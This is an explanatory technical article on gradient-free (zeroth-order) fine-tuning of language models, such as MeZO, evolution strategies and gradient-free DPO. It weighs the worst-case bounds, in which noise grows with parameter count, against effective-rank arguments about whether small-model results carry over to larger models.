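# Do gradient-free fine-tuning results on small language models carry over to larger ones?

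## How gradient-free fine-tuning works

Gradient-free (or zeroth-order) fine-tuning adjusts a language model after its main training. It makes small random changes to the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, scores the altered copies, and moves the weights towards the changes that scored better. Ordinary (first-order) training uses backpropagation to compute how the score depends on every weight, which can take several times as much memory as running the model. Gradient-free fine-tuning takes little more memory than running the model.

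Much of the evidence for gradient-free fine-tuning comes from small models, especially for training on human preferences. Huang and Galatolo (2026), in *Contrastive Activation-Guided Zeroth-Order Preference Optimisation for Memory-Efficient LLM Alignment*, tested a gradient-free method on Qwen2.5-1.5B, an open model with 1.5 billion weights, and it performed about as well as direct preference optimisation (DPO), a widely used gradient-based method. What a developer with a model several hundred times larger can conclude from this result depends on what such a method does at each step and on which part of the result the developer wants to rely on.

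### Why backpropagation costs memory

A loss is a number that measures how badly a model does on a batch of examples. For language models it is usually the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct text. For a model with *d* weights, the gradient of the loss is a list of *d* slopes, each showing how fast the loss would rise if one weight alone increased. First-order training moves every weight slightly against its slope.

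Backpropagation computes all *d* slopes in one sweep from the network's output back to its input. Computing a layer's slopes requires the intermediate values (activations) that the layer received during the forward pass, which is one run of the model on its input. The computer therefore has to store these activations until the sweep reaches that layer. When it runs only a forward pass, it can discard a layer's activations once the next layer has used them. Training with backpropagation also requires storing the gradient itself, and Adam, the usual optimiser, keeps two running averages for every weight.

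Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues (2019), in *ZeRO*, calculated the memory needed to train a model of 1.5 billion weights with Adam. The weights and the gradient, both at 16-bit precision, take 3 GB each. A 32-bit copy of the weights and each of Adam's two averages take another 6 GB apiece, for a total of 24 GB, or 16 bytes per weight. Activations for 32 sequences of about a thousand tokens add about 60 GB. *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) still uses the 16-byte convention. *MegaTrain* (2026) leaves out the 32-bit copy and counts 12 bytes per weight, or 840 GB for a model of 70 billion weights before any activations.

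The best-known figure for the memory saved comes from Malladi, Gao and colleagues (2023), who introduced the gradient-free method MeZO in *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Just Forward Passes*. They found that first-order training used up to 12 times as much memory as inference (316 GB against 26 GB for a model of 13 billion weights). This is the upper end, measured without gradient checkpointing, a common technique that stores only some activations and recomputes the rest. By Rajbhandari and colleagues' estimate, checkpointing would cut the 60 GB above to about 8 GB but add a third more computation. Huang and Galatolo measured a smaller ratio on their 1.5-billion-weight model, 26.94 GB against 11.08 GB with sequences of 2,048 tokens. *MegaTrain* describes full-precision training of models with more than 100 billion weights on a single graphics processor (GPU). Backpropagation does use substantial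 memory, but engineers keep finding ways to reduce it, which weakens the case for going without gradients.

### The two-point estimate and MeZO

Most gradient-free fine-tuning rests on a formula that goes back to work by James Spall in 1992. Write θ for the list of weights, *L* for the loss, and *z* for a list of random numbers as long as θ, each drawn from a standard normal distribution. With a small perturbation scale ε, the two-point estimate of the gradient is

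$$\hat g=\frac{L(\theta+\epsilon z)-L(\theta-\epsilon z)}{2\epsilon}\,z .$$

The fraction is the slope of the loss along the random direction *z*, and multiplying it by *z* gives a change for each weight. For small ε, the estimate equals $zz^{\top}\nabla L$, where ∇*L* is the true gradient. The matrix $zz^{\top}$ averages to the identity, so the mean of many such estimates is the true gradient. But a single estimate contains only one measured number about the gradient's *d* slopes.

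A naive implementation of the formula doubles the memory that inference needs, because *z* is as large as the model. MeZO avoids this by storing the random number generator's seed instead of *z*. Restarting the generator from the same seed produces the same sequence, so the computer can regenerate *z* whenever it needs it. One step runs as follows.

1. Draw a batch of examples and a random seed.
2. Start the generator from the seed and add ε times the next random number to each weight in turn. Run the batch through the model and record the loss, ℓ₊.
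3. Restart the generator and subtract 2ε times the same numbers, which brings the weights to θ − εz. Run the batch again and record ℓ₋.
4. Restart the generator and add ε times the numbers, which restores the original weights.
5. Compute the slope (ℓ₊ − ℓ₋)/2ε. Restart the generator a last time and subtract from each weight the slope times its random number times the learning rate.

Suppose the two losses are 2.306 and 2.300 and ε is 0.001. The slope is then (2.306 − 2.300)/(2 × 0.001) = 3. The loss rises along *z*, so the weights move in the opposite direction, three times as far as they would for a slope of 1.

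The same trick makes the record of a whole training run tiny. Anyone who has the original model, the starting seed and the slope from each step can rebuild the tuned model without the training data. Malladi and colleagues put this record at under 0.1 MB for a model with 66 billion weights trained for 20,000 steps. All the information the run took from its data is in the 20,000 slopes, each stored in two bytes.

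Compute is naturally measured in forward passes, and a MeZO step takes two. The rest of the step can add very little time. In *Inference-Native Zeroth-Order Optimization for LLMs*, Li and Ding (2026) found that their complete step on Qwen3-14B took 1.16% longer than the matching inference alone. Averaging *n* perturbations per step gives a steadier estimate but takes 2*n* passes. Malladi and colleagues saw only marginal gains from this at a fixed number of passes, so they kept *n* at 1. They also tried an estimator that needs only one pass per step, but it did worse even with twice as many steps.

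### Evolution strategies

Evolution strategies (ES) draw many perturbations before each update and weight each by its score. With *N* perturbed copies (the population size), a learning rate α, and $R_i$ for the reward earned by the copy with weights $\theta+\epsilon z_i$, the update is

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\frac{\alpha}{N\epsilon}\sum_{i=1}^{N}R_i\,z_i .$$

*Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (Salimans, Ho and colleagues, 2017) used this rule to train small networks to play Atari games and control simulated robots. Training ran on up to 1,440 parallel workers, which only had to exchange scores because each could regenerate the others' perturbations from shared seeds. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) applied the rule to all the weights of language models, with a population of 30 perturbed copies. Each copy answers a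 set of problems, and a reward function scores the answers. The program then subtracts the population's mean score from each copy's score and divides by the standard deviation, so the update moves the weights towards copies that scored above average and away from those that scored below it.

If the ES population consists of one mirrored pair, *z* and −*z*, the ES sum reduces to the formula for the two-point estimate, with a reward in place of a loss. In practice, the two methods differ in the number of perturbations and the kind of score.

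If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, a tiny change to the weights almost never changes the reward. Its gradient is therefore zero nearly everywhere, so backpropagation can't show how to improve the weights. ES instead maximizes the average reward over models whose weights are randomly perturbed around θ. This average changes smoothly with θ, even though the reward itself jumps. MeZO can in principle optimize such rewards too. Malladi and colleagues used it to train directly on accuracy, though cross-entropy generally gave better models.

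Coarse rewards can also produce ties. In *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Cho and Han (2026) tested mirrored pairs of copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B on batches of 16 mathematics problems, and in 19% of pairs both copies got the same number right. Such a pair contributes nothing to the update. Cross-entropy varies continuously, so it almost never ties. Rescaling the scores can do further damage in small populations. With only two mirrored pairs, dividing by the standard deviation gives a trivial difference in reward the same weight as a large one. Cho and Han's runs with this setup collapsed on models from 0.5 to 7 billion weights, but not when the rescaling was switched off. The difference between MeZO's single pair and the population of 30 in Qiu and colleagues' work therefore partly reflects different rewards and implementations. Reported population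 sizes are weak evidence about the effect of model size unless the rewards and implementations match.

### Preference training without a gradient

Preference data consist of a prompt *x* with two responses, one that people preferred ($y_w$) and one that they rejected ($y_l$). Training usually starts from a model that has already gone through supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on example responses. A frozen copy of that model serves as the reference. The DPO loss, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived, is

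$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta)=-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\bigl(\beta(\lambda_w-\lambda_l)\bigr)\right],$$

where $\lambda_w=\log\pi_\theta(y_w|x)-\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w|x)$ and $\lambda_l$ is the same difference for the rejected response. Here $\pi_\theta(y|x)$ is the probability that the model being trained assigns to a response, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model's probability, σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and 𝔼 is the average over the data. The difference $\lambda_w$ measures how much more likely the preferred response has become since training began, and $\lambda_l$ measures the same for the rejected response. The loss falls as $\lambda_w$ increases relative to $\lambda_l$. The constant β controls how strongly the objective keeps the model close to the reference.

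Before training, the model and the reference are identical, so every pair has a margin of zero and a loss of log 2, about 0.693. If training raises the log-probability of the preferred response by 2 and lowers that of the rejected one by 3, then with β at 0.1 the margin is 0.5 and the loss is about 0.474. Because the loss depends only on the margin, it can fall even when the preferred response becomes less likely, as long as the log-probability of the rejected one drops further. This is a known problem with DPO called likelihood displacement.

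First-order DPO differentiates this expression by backpropagating through both responses. The gradient-free version computes the loss twice on the same pairs, at θ + εz and at θ − εz, and puts the two values into the two-point formula. The rest of DPO can stay the same. The reference probabilities are the same for both evaluations because the perturbation does not change the frozen copy. Huang and Galatolo add a third forward pass to pick directions in which the two responses produce different activations, instead of drawing directions from the whole weight space.

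Gradient-free fine-tuning doesn't strictly need a loss value. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment*, record only whether each perturbation makes both the preferred response more likely and the rejected one less likely. They combine many of these one-bit results into a direction, and in practice perturb only the model's output layer.

The DPO loss is smooth, so anyone with enough memory can compute its gradient. A developer would forgo the gradient mainly to save memory, so it is natural to compare gradient-free preference training with first-order DPO. Qiu and colleagues, whose rewards have no usable gradient, compared ES with reinforcement learning instead.

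### Four things that might carry over

An experiment on a small model yields several findings at once, and a larger model might inherit some of them without the rest.

1. Training works at all. The tuned model is better than the one it started from. This is the weakest of the four claims, and small models do not always meet it: in Huang and Galatolo's experiment plain MeZO left the model worse than its SFT starting point.
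2. The ranking of methods. If one gradient-free method beats another at 1.5 billion weights, it also does so at 500 billion. Anyone who chooses a method by testing candidates on small models relies on this.
3. The gap to first-order training. This can mean the difference in final quality, or the slowdown factor: how many times more steps the gradient-free method needs for the same improvement. Malladi and colleagues gave MeZO 20,000 steps and first-order training 625 on their larger models, but those were budgets and not a measured slowdown.
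4. Settings and cost. These include the learning rate, the perturbation scale, the population size and the total number of forward passes. Some are delicate even on a small model. In 16-bit arithmetic a very small ε makes the difference between the two losses hard to resolve, and a large one measures the loss too far from the current weights, so Huang and Galatolo searched over values from 0.00005 to 0.001. Repeating such a search on a very large model could cost more than the training run it is meant to prepare.

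Gradient-free training could improve a very large model, and the methods could rank in the same order as they do on small models, yet training could still need so many steps that it would be too expensive to be practical.

The main dispute is over the slowdown factor. If it grows in proportion to $d^{a}$, the scaling exponent *a* measures how much size matters, and there are three broad positions on its value.

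- Small-model results do not carry over, because the noise in the estimate grows with the number of weights and the slowdown grows with it, which in the classical worst case puts *a* at 1.
- They do carry over, because only a few directions in weight space matter for fine-tuning and their number does not grow in step with the model, as both Malladi and colleagues and Liang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *The Blessing of Dimensionality in LLM Fine-tuning*, argue, so that *a* is close to 0.
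- Larger models are easier to tune this way, because helpful perturbations lie more densely around their weights, as *Neural Thickets* (2026) reports for models from 0.5 to 32 billion weights, and *a* could even be negative.

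## The case against carrying over: noise grows with parameter count

In the classical worst case, the slowdown grows in proportion to the number of weights, *d*. A two-point estimate measures only one number, so it captures less of the gradient as *d* grows.

### The noise in one estimate

Write *g* for the true gradient, so that for small ε the two-point estimate is $\hat g=(z\cdot g)\,z$. A normal distribution in *d* dimensions has no preferred direction, so the first axis can point along *g* without changing anything. Then $z\cdot g=\|g\|z_1$, and the expected squared length of the estimate is

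$$\mathbb{E}\|\hat g\|^2=\|g\|^2\,\mathbb{E}\left[z_1^2\,(z_1^2+z_2^2+\dots+z_d^2)\right]=\|g\|^2\,\bigl(3+(d-1)\bigr)=(d+2)\,\|g\|^2 .$$

The average of $z_1^4$ is 3, and each of the other *d* − 1 products averages 1, so the total averages *d* + 2. The mean of the estimate is *g*, which accounts for only 1 of these *d* + 2 parts, and the remaining *d* + 1 are noise. The exact kind of perturbation makes little difference, since Malladi and colleagues obtained *d* instead of *d* + 2 for random directions of fixed length √*d*.

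The direction of the estimate is just as unreliable as its length. The cosine of the angle between the estimate and the gradient is $|z_1|/\|z\|$. Each of the *d* coordinates contributes equally, on average, to the squared length of *z*, so the squared cosine averages 1/*d* and a typical cosine is about 1/√*d*. The cosine is never negative, so a small enough step does not raise the loss on the batch that produced the estimate. But at 1.5 billion weights, the estimate is typically at about 89.9985 degrees to the gradient.

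Averaging *n* independent perturbations divides the noise by *n*, so the squared length falls to $(1+(d+1)/n)\|g\|^2$. The useful part is still 1, which puts the squared alignment near

$$\frac{n}{n+d}.$$

The alignment depends only on the ratio of perturbations (*n*) to weights (*d*), so keeping it the same requires increasing the number of perturbations in proportion to the number of weights. A model with a trillion weights needs about 667 times as many perturbations as one with 1.5 billion. The table scales the population of 30 that Qiu and colleagues used for evolution strategies in this proportion, starting from 1.5 billion weights.

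| Weights trained | Typical alignment of one estimate | Perturbations for the same alignment |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 0.000026 | 30 |
| 70 billion | 0.0000038 | 1,400 |
| 1 trillion | 0.000001 | 20,000 |

Even the 30 perturbations in the first row give an alignment of only about 0.00014. Raising the squared alignment to one half would take as many perturbations as there are weights, which means three billion forward passes for a single step at the smallest size.

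Near-orthogonality alone does not prove that training fails. Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Dynamics of Zeroth-Order Optimization*, accept that the estimate and the gradient are almost at right angles in a large model. They argue that a step should be judged by how it changes the model's outputs, and that the error in this change depends on the number of perturbations and the size of the output, but not on the parameter count *d*. To conclude that the noise slows training, a sceptic must also make an assumption about the loss.

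### From noise to slowdown

The usual assumption is smoothness: there is a number ℓ such that the slope of the loss along any direction changes at a rate of at most ℓ. A step with learning rate η then changes the loss, on average, by at most

$$-\eta\,\|g\|^2+\tfrac{1}{2}\,\ell\,\eta^2\,\mathbb{E}\|\hat g\|^2 .$$

The first term is the progress from moving downhill. The second is the most by which curvature can reduce that progress, and it grows with the squared length of the full step, including the noise.

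With the exact gradient, the best learning rate is 1/ℓ, and the guaranteed decrease in the loss is $\|g\|^2/2\ell$. The two-point estimate's squared length is *d* + 2 times larger, so the best learning rate and the guaranteed decrease both shrink by that factor. Gradient-free training then needs *d* + 2 times as many steps for the same guarantee. Noise from sampling batches does not change this ratio, because it affects both calculations in the same way. Malladi and colleagues reject the pessimistic conclusion but derive the same factor of *d* when nothing more is known about the loss.

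Averaging over more perturbations does not solve the problem. With *n* perturbations per step, the number of steps falls to about (*n* + *d*)/*n* times the first-order number, but each step takes *n* times as many forward passes. The total number of forward passes is proportional to *n* + *d*, so it barely changes while *n* is much smaller than *d*. A developer can, however, spread the perturbations over more machines.

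Yu, Zhou and colleagues make this argument in *Zeroth-Order Fine-Tuning of LLMs in Random Subspaces*. They attribute the gap in quality between gradient-free and first-order training of large language models to variance that grows with parameter count, and they designed their own gradient-free method to perturb fewer directions.

### The classical bounds

Mathematicians have proved versions of this result for whole classes of functions, most of them convex. A convex function is bowl-shaped, so a straight line between two points on its graph never passes below the graph. In *Random Gradient-Free Minimization of Convex Functions*, Nesterov and Spokoiny (2017) proved that methods with normally distributed random directions usually need at most *d* times as many iterations as standard gradient methods. In an earlier paper of the same title, Nesterov (2011) showed that with acceleration, a standard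 way of speeding up gradient methods, the gradient-free method's bound is still *d* times larger than that of its gradient-based counterpart. For smooth functions that are not convex, which are closer to neural networks, Nesterov could guarantee only that the method reaches a point where the gradient is small, and the number of steps again grows in proportion to *d*.

The factor of *d* also appeared when Nesterov ran the method on a quadratic function in which each variable is tied to its neighbours, as in a chain of springs. To reach the highest accuracy in the test, the gradient-free method needed about 31,055 × *d* iterations and ordinary gradient descent needed 7,654, a slowdown of roughly 4*d*. Nesterov attributed the extra factor of 4 to a cautious step size. However, this function's curvature is spread over a large share of its directions.

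The calculation above assumed a vanishingly small ε, but a perturbation of fixed ε gets longer as the number of weights grows. Nesterov's guarantee for smooth convex functions therefore requires ε to shrink roughly in proportion to 1/*d*. If 0.001 were just small enough at 1.5 billion weights, ε would have to be about 0.0000015 at a trillion. Neighbouring 16-bit numbers around 0.02, a typical size for a weight, are at least 0.000015 apart, so rounding would erase most of the perturbation. This too is a worst-case requirement, and ε may not need to shrink so fast in practice.

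In *Optimal rates for zero-order convex optimization*, Duchi, Jordan and colleagues (2013) proved that no gradient-free method can keep the slowdown far below *d* times on every problem. In their setting, the method minimises the average of many convex losses. At each step it draws one sample and measures its loss at two points, much as MeZO scores both perturbed copies on the same batch. Suppose the gradients have a typical length of at most *G* and the solution lies within a distance *R* of the centre of the search region. After *k* steps, the best gradient-free methods have an error of order $GR\sqrt{d/k}$, compared with $GR/\sqrt{k}$ for methods that use the gradient. Gradient-free methods therefore need on the order of *d*/δ² steps to reach a given accuracy δ, instead of 1/δ².

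Their lower bound is on the error of the best possible method on its hardest problem. If *k* is at least *d*, this error is at least $GR\sqrt{d/k}/24$. If *k* is smaller than *d*, meaning the method has taken fewer steps than there are weights, the error is at least *GR*/24 however many steps it has taken. Duchi and colleagues also found that methods using only one value per sample do much worse, needing on the order of *d*²/δ² steps.

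In preference training, the only feedback can be which of two versions is better. Jamieson, Nowak and Recht (2012) studied this case in *Query Complexity of Derivative-Free Optimization*, for smooth functions that curve upwards at some minimum rate in every direction. Their hard examples are at least $2^{d/8}$ identical round bowls, with their lowest points at different, widely separated corners of a *d*-dimensional cube. Each comparison gives at most one bit of information, so even with an error-free judge, a method needs at least *d*/8 comparisons to be sure of identifying the right bowl. That is about 190 million comparisons for 1.5 billion weights and 125 billion for a trillion.

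If normally distributed noise in the scores makes the judge err more often on close calls, Jamieson and colleagues' bound on the error is proportional to $\sqrt{d/T}$ after *T* comparisons. Seeing the noisy scores directly gives a bound with the same dependence on *d* and *T*. Both results assume fresh noise in each evaluation, so they fit human ratings or randomly sampled responses better than they fit gradient-free DPO, which evaluates both perturbed copies on the same stored pairs, canceling much of the noise.

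The dependence on size remains even when the scores have no noise. Kerger (2026) proved in *Closing the Oracle-Complexity Gap in Derivative-Free Convex Optimization* that a method with exact function values needs at least on the order of *d*²/log *d* evaluations to reach an accuracy of about 1/√*d*, while a method with gradients needs on the order of *d*. An AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol Pro, found the argument, and Kerger published a version for the proof checker Lean. The theorem covers deterministic methods and convex functions that can have sharp corners. It does not apply directly to fine-tuning, because MeZO makes random choices and the usual training losses are smooth.

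The sceptic can also point to reinforcement learning as an alternative that avoids the dependence on *d*, the number of weights. For language models, it usually samples different responses, scores them, and uses backpropagation to make the better ones more likely. It explores the space of actions, while evolution strategies explore the space of weights. *Contrasting Exploration in Parameter and Action Space* (Vemula, Sun and Bagnell, 2019) compares the two for control problems with smooth objectives. To bring the average squared gradient down to δ, exploring weights takes at most on the order of *d*²/δ³ noisy trials. Exploring actions takes at most on the order of *p*²*H*⁴/δ⁴, where *p* is the number of dimensions of an action and *H* is the number of actions in a row. The second bound does not depend on *d* because the method computes exactly how each weight affects the action.

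Vemula and colleagues' experiments followed this pattern. Exploring actions worked better for a small image classifier with 21,840 weights that received only a reward for each guess. In linear regression, adding inputs slowed down exploration of the weights but not of the actions. Exploring weights worked better for two simulated robots with very small linear controllers once the task required long sequences of actions. A long response from a language model is also a long sequence, so these results do not show that exploring actions is always better. They do support the sceptic's argument about scale, because at a fixed response length only the bound for exploring weights gets worse as the model grows.

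The *d*² in that bound probably overstates the penalty. Vemula and colleagues' bound grows with *d*² even when trials are noise-free, a case where Nesterov proved a bound proportional to *d* for smooth functions. Both of their bounds are also upper limits, so comparing them is weaker evidence than comparing measured trial counts.

### What a worst-case bound can establish

A lower bound such as Duchi and colleagues' means that, for every method, a class of functions contains at least one on which the method does that badly. Other functions in the class may be far easier. The bounds for convex functions also apply to any larger class that includes non-convex ones, because adding functions doesn't remove the hard ones. The losses from fine-tuning a pretrained language model are a very small part of that larger class, which may exclude the hard functions, and the theorem doesn't show whether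 it does.

The actual slowdown can be much smaller than *d*. Suppose the loss is the sum of the squares of 200 weights and doesn't depend on the model's other weights. This function is smooth and convex, so the guarantee of "at most about *d* times as many steps" applies. But noise in the other weights does no harm, because changing them doesn't affect the loss. Repeating the earlier calculation with only the 200 relevant weights gives a 202-fold slowdown, whether the model has 1.5 billion weights or a trillion.

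*DPZero* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024), a paper on gradient-free fine-tuning with private data, states that the penalty is unavoidable unless the problem has additional structure. Fine-tuning evidently has some, because Malladi and colleagues improved models of up to 66 billion weights in 20,000 steps, where the worst-case theory gives almost no guarantee of progress. The slopes recorded in such a run hold only 320,000 bits, far too few to choose a separate direction of change for each of 66 billion weights.

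### Why a success at 1.5 billion weights could mislead

The sceptic's more defensible claim is therefore that the slowdown is proportional to *d*, with a very small constant. This would happen if a small, fixed share of the directions in weight space mattered for fine-tuning, so that a larger model had proportionally more of them. The sceptic cannot defend a slowdown equal to *d*, which at 1.5 billion weights would turn 625 first-order steps into about 940 billion gradient-free ones.

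The two step budgets in Malladi and colleagues' larger experiments differ by a factor of 32. If that were the slowdown at 1.5 billion weights, and it grew in proportion to the number of weights, it would be about 1,500 at 70 billion weights and 21,000 at a trillion. If first-order training also needed the same number of steps at every size, a gradient-free run that took 20,000 steps at 1.5 billion weights would take about 13 million at a trillion.

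Each forward pass would also take more computation, roughly in proportion to *d* in a model that uses all its weights for every token. Going from 1.5 billion to a trillion weights would therefore multiply the computation for the whole gradient-free run by about 440,000, compared with 667 for first-order training. A developer who chose the method to save memory would pay far more for the extra computation than the saved memory was worth.

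An experiment at 1.5 billion weights could not reveal any of this, because it measures the slowdown at only one size. A slowdown of 32 there is compatible with a scaling exponent of 0 or of 1. Huang and Galatolo's result at that size, about level with first-order DPO, is therefore compatible with failure on a frontier model. Their ranking of methods is too, since the noise could slow all of them by the same factor. Plain MeZO failed to improve on the SFT model in the same experiment, which fits the sceptic's account, but unsuitable settings could also explain it.

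The assumption used to derive a slowdown from the noise remains open. The calculation takes ℓ, the largest curvature in any direction, and applies it to the noise in all *d* directions. Zhang and colleagues show that this amounts to setting the effective rank, roughly the number of directions that matter, equal to *d*. The classical hard cases are similar. Jamieson and colleagues use bowls that are equally steep on all sides, and Duchi and colleagues use linear losses that can slope along every axis. The slowdown grows in proportion to *d* only if the number of directions that matter in fine-tuning grows in proportion to the number of weights. The classical argument guarantees this by making the strongest possible assumption, that every direction matters equally.

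## The case for carrying over: only a few directions matter

The loss of a pretrained model may be almost flat in most directions. If we calculate the slowdown from the actual curvature in each direction, instead of assuming the largest curvature in all of them, it can be far smaller than *d*.

### One step on a curved loss

Close to the current weights, a quadratic function approximates the loss. The Hessian, a matrix *H* with one row and one column per weight, describes its curvature: for a direction *v* of length 1, $v^{\top}Hv$ is the rate at which the slope changes along *v*. Subtracting η times the two-point estimate from the weights changes the loss by

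$$-\eta\,g\cdot\hat g+\tfrac12\,\eta^2\,\hat g^{\top}H\hat g .$$

The first term averages $-\eta\|g\|^2$, because the mean of the estimate is *g*. For the second, choose axes along which *H* is diagonal, with curvatures $h_1,\dots,h_d$. Coordinate *i* of the estimate is $(z\cdot g)z_i$, and its square averages $\|g\|^2+2g_i^2$. Multiplying by $h_i$ and adding up over all the coordinates gives

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\hat g^{\top}H\hat g\right]=\|g\|^2\,\mathrm{tr}(H)+2\,g^{\top}Hg ,$$

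where the trace tr(*H*) is the sum of all *d* curvatures. Write κ for the curvature along the gradient, $g^{\top}Hg/\|g\|^2$, and assume that it is positive. The expected change in the loss is then

$$-\eta\,\|g\|^2+\tfrac12\,\eta^2\,\|g\|^2\,\bigl(\mathrm{tr}(H)+2\kappa\bigr).$$

A step with the exact gradient gives the same expression with κ alone in the brackets. In both cases the best learning rate is 1 divided by the bracket, and the largest decrease is $\|g\|^2/2$ divided by the bracket. The slowdown factor is the ratio of the two brackets:

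$$2+\frac{\mathrm{tr}(H)}{\kappa}.$$

If every direction has the same curvature ℓ, the trace is *d*ℓ and κ is ℓ, so the slowdown is *d* + 2, as in the worst case. If the effective rank (the trace divided by the largest curvature) is 200 and the gradient points along the sharpest direction, the slowdown is 202 at any parameter count, as it was for the loss that depends on only 200 weights.

The gradient may also point along a direction with lower curvature. If κ is a tenth of the largest curvature, the formula gives a slowdown of 2,002. But this assumes that first-order training uses a learning rate of ten times 1/ℓ, which would make it unstable along the sharpest direction after a few steps. If first-order training is held to 1/ℓ, the slowdown is about 380. With that limit, the slowdown lies between *r* + 2 and 2*r* for any effective rank *r* above 4, so the effective rank is a reasonable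 estimate of the slowdown.

### The theorem behind MeZO

Malladi and colleagues turned this idea into a theorem about losses that need not be quadratic. They assume that some matrix *H*, with largest curvature at most ℓ and effective rank at most *r*, bounds the curvature of the loss from above in every direction. The bound has to hold throughout a neighbourhood of the current weights. One step with *n* normally distributed perturbations then has a guaranteed decrease in the loss that is smaller than the guarantee for stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the plainest first-order method, by a factor of

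$$\gamma=\frac{r+n+1}{n},$$

apart from a negligible correction. The learning rate has to be smaller by the same factor. For MeZO's single perturbation, the factor is *r* + 2.

A second result extends this from one step to a whole run. It holds when the squared gradient is at least a constant multiple of the gap between the loss and its minimum, and the noise from sampling batches fades as that gap closes. The number of steps needed to reach a given loss then grows by a factor of order *r*/*n* + 1.

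The rate no longer depends on the number of weights, *d*, but the assumption still does. The neighbourhood's radius is η*dG*, where η is the learning rate and *G* is the length of the largest gradient on any single example, because a random step could in the worst case be nearly that long. A typical gradient-free step is about √*d* times as long as a first-order step at the same learning rate. The larger the model, the farther from the current weights its curvature has to stay concentrated in a few directions. This may be harmless, since the vector of weights also gets longer, but the theorem assumes that the curvature stays concentrated and doesn't prove it.

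Malladi and colleagues expect a low effective rank because of pretraining. Their theory assumes that the model has, in effect, already trained for many steps on the fine-tuning task. A prompt makes this assumption more plausible because it makes the task resemble pretraining. For example, the model can classify a film review by filling in a word such as "great" or "terrible" after it. Malladi and colleagues tested how much prompts matter on RoBERTa-large, which has about 350 million weights, using 16 examples per class and 10,000 forward passes.

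| Task | Accuracy before training, with prompt | After MeZO, with prompt | After MeZO, without prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment (2 classes) | 79.0% | 89.6% | 51.9% |
| Entailment (3 classes) | 50.2% | 65.1% | 34.8% |
| Question type (6 classes) | 32.0% | 66.7% | 19.5% |

Without a prompt, MeZO barely beat guessing, even with a wider learning-rate search. Prompts clearly matter, but the experiment does not measure curvature. The prompted model also started well ahead, which could explain part of the difference without any change in effective rank.

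Comparing ways to train the same model gives more direct evidence against a slowdown proportional to *d*. Malladi and colleagues trained all the weights, and also used LoRA and prefix tuning, which train a small set of added weights without changing the original ones. On the 66-billion-weight model, these sets have 19 million and 6 million weights. On RoBERTa-large, all three approaches converged at similar rates, whereas a slowdown proportional to the number of trained weights should make the small sets train hundreds or thousands of times faster. However, the added weights may have sharper curvature than the original ones, and training fewer weights of one model differs from training a smaller model.

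We can't infer the effective rank *r* from the step budgets, because they don't measure how much slower gradient-free training is. If *r* were 200, matching 625 first-order steps would take about 126,000 gradient-free steps, about six times the 20,000 that Malladi and colleagues used on their larger models. On RoBERTa-large, they used 100,000 gradient-free steps and 1,000 first-order steps. The theorem also compares MeZO with SGD, while the first-order runs used Adam.

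### The same result for private training

Zhang and colleagues proved a related result for training with differential privacy, which limits how much any one training example can affect the finished model. The usual method caps each example's contribution to the gradient and adds random noise. Applying this method directly to two-point estimates gives an error bound proportional to $d\sqrt r$, which still grows with the model size $d$ even when the effective rank $r$ is low.

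Their algorithm, DPZero, adds noise to one number, the measured slope, instead of *d* numbers. Only the slope needs protection, because the direction *z* is random and contains no information about the data. DPZero also uses a lower cap on the slope, because slopes very rarely come close to their theoretical maximum. The bound on the average squared gradient falls to $\sqrt r$ times a factor that grows only with the logarithm of *d*. DPZero needs about *r* times as many steps as private first-order training.

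This theorem has stricter conditions than the one for MeZO. The curvature bound must hold everywhere, and it limits downward as well as upward curvature. The perturbation scale ε must also shrink at least as fast as 1/*d*, which brings back the classical theory's rounding problem.

Zhang and colleagues checked the result on quadratic functions with *d* variables, where *d* ranged from 20 to 2,000. DPZero's error hardly depended on *d* when the effective rank grew with the logarithm of *d*, but it grew with *d* when the effective rank equalled *d*. The theory therefore works when its assumption holds, but Zhang and colleagues set the effective ranks themselves, so the test doesn't show whether language models meet that assumption.

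### How flat the other directions have to be

Effective rank can be low even when no direction is perfectly flat. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a Hessian whose *i*-th largest curvature is 1/*i* of the largest, for which the effective rank grows only with the logarithm of *d*. Other patterns of small curvatures can make the effective rank high.

| Curvatures, relative to the largest | Effective rank at 1.5 billion weights | At 1 trillion weights |
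|---|---|---|
| 200 directions at 1, the rest at 0 | 200 | 200 |
| *i*-th largest at 1/*i* | 22 | 28 |
| 200 directions at 1, the rest at one millionth | 1,700 | 1,000,200 |

On a plot, the first and last rows would look the same, with 200 outliers and a large mass of curvatures at zero. Malladi and colleagues cite studies that found this pattern in neural networks and state that the number of outliers is an upper limit on the effective rank. This limit holds only if the other curvatures add up to almost nothing. In the last row they add up to a million, and the scaling exponent approaches 1 for very large models.

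Many of these studies measured small networks. *PyHessian* (2019), for example, reports the Hessian traces of image classifiers with 20 to 56 layers. Malladi and colleagues thought that measuring the effective rank of a large language model directly would take too much computation, and Li and colleagues wrote in 2026 that it was still difficult to verify that this rank does not depend on *d*. *Elucidating Subspace Perturbation in Zeroth-Order Optimization* (2025) nevertheless describes the assumption that the rank is independent of *d* as "already validated in prior work", and cites as part of its evidence that gradient-free training converges quickly on models with billions of weights. The assumption was meant to explain that fast convergence, so the convergence adds little independent support.

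Researchers have measured the two parts of the ratio separately. For a random *z*, the quantity $z^{\top}Hz$ averages to the trace, and three forward passes are enough to estimate it:

$$z^{\top}Hz\approx\frac{L(\theta+\epsilon z)-2L(\theta)+L(\theta-\epsilon z)}{\epsilon^2}.$$

*Zeroth-Order Optimization Finds Flat Minima* (2025) uses extra forward passes to track the trace during gradient-free fine-tuning of RoBERTa-large. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) estimates the trace from squared gradients, a shortcut that works if the model fits its data well. *Learning Rate Matters* (2026) estimates the largest curvature from LoRA fine-tuning at several model sizes. Dividing a trace from one of these studies by a largest curvature from another would be meaningless, because the training setups differ.

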